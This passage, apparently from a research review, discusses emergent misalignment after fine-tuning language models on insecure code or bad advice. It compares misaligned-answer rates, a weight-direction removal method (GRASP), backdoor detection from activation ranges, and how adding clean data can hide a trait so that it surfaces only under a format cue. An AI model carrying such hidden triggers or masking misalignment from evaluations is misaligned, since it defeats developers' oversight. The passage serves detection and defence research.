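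The insecure-code results suggest that format was part of what GRASP removed. After ordinary training, 59.1% of answers counted as misaligned without a filter and 4.0% with one. GRASP reduced both rates to 0. Most of the difference between 59.1% and 4.0% probably came from answers that were incoherent or consisted of code. Drake and Eberstadt's models also often gave such answers to ordinary questions.

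Drake and Eberstadt's measurements raise a more serious doubt. They estimated a misalignment direction from activations and measured how much of the LoRA weight change lay along it in five late layers. After training on insecure code, the share was 3.7 times the 1 in 5,120 expected by chance, but still only about 0.07% of the squared size of the change. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues used the coding version of the model and a different kind of direction, so the results are not directly comparable. But if the trait dominated the weight change, the share should be much larger, unless the two methods measure different things.

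Nadaf's experiments also show that the choice of direction matters. Blocking trait directions in the gradients barely changed the share of misaligned answers, which was 26.6% with the block and 26.7% without it. Those directions came from the base model's activations, whereas GRASP uses the weight change itself, so this result does not contradict GRASP.

Good evidence supports looking for the misalignment direction separately in each dataset. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai et al., 2026) compared these directions in versions of the same Olmo model fine-tuned on different data. The directions from medical and financial advice were similar, with a cosine of 0.77, while those from medical advice and insecure code were almost perpendicular, at −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misalignment from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code direction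 from the same model raised it to 15.28%.

Li and colleagues also dispute the idea that the model takes on a general evil persona. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to prompts whose activations in the base model were closer to those of the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Base models instructed to be evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind. These results are compatible with the persona formula if fine-tuning raises the malicious persona's probability more for some prompts than for others, but that would mean the trait doesn't spread evenly to every subject.

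How far an unintended trait spreads can also depend on the fine-tuning method. Drake and Eberstadt trained models on the same insecure code and found misalignment in 3.4% of answers after LoRA and 0.3% after full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. They suggest that LoRA has less room to learn the narrow task separately, so it reuses an existing direction. With bad medical advice, however, both methods produced misalignment in more than 20% of answers.

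When the assumptions fail, the theorem does not apply, but the algorithm still finds and blocks a first direction. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues recommend inspecting that direction and deciding whether it is worth removing. A developer can find a candidate direction without labels, but still has to judge what it represents.

### Detecting traits and testing for them

Detection can use more than the first direction. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) kept the first 20 singular directions from each of two matrices per layer. They recorded the normal range of the model's activations along each direction and flagged any input whose activations fell outside that range. They tested this on models with backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a particular cue. The method flagged at least 93% of the answers to prompts with the cue in eight of nine set-ups,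 and 67% in the ninth. It mistakenly flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs.

In one of these models, the twelfth direction was the one that clearly separated prompts with the cue from prompts without it, and GRASP would have missed it in that matrix. In ordinary instruction-tuned models, the main directions corresponded to things like mathematics, translation and emoji, so a prominent direction is often something the developers meant to teach.

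Mixing harmless examples into a dataset can hide an unintended trait. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversations. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but the rate was 25.0% when the prompt asked for answers in a code-like format. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that adding clean data can even strengthen a trait by tying it to a cue that only the affected examples contain. Developers who add clean data to a suspect dataset should therefore also test the model on unrelated questions written in the style of the suspect examples.
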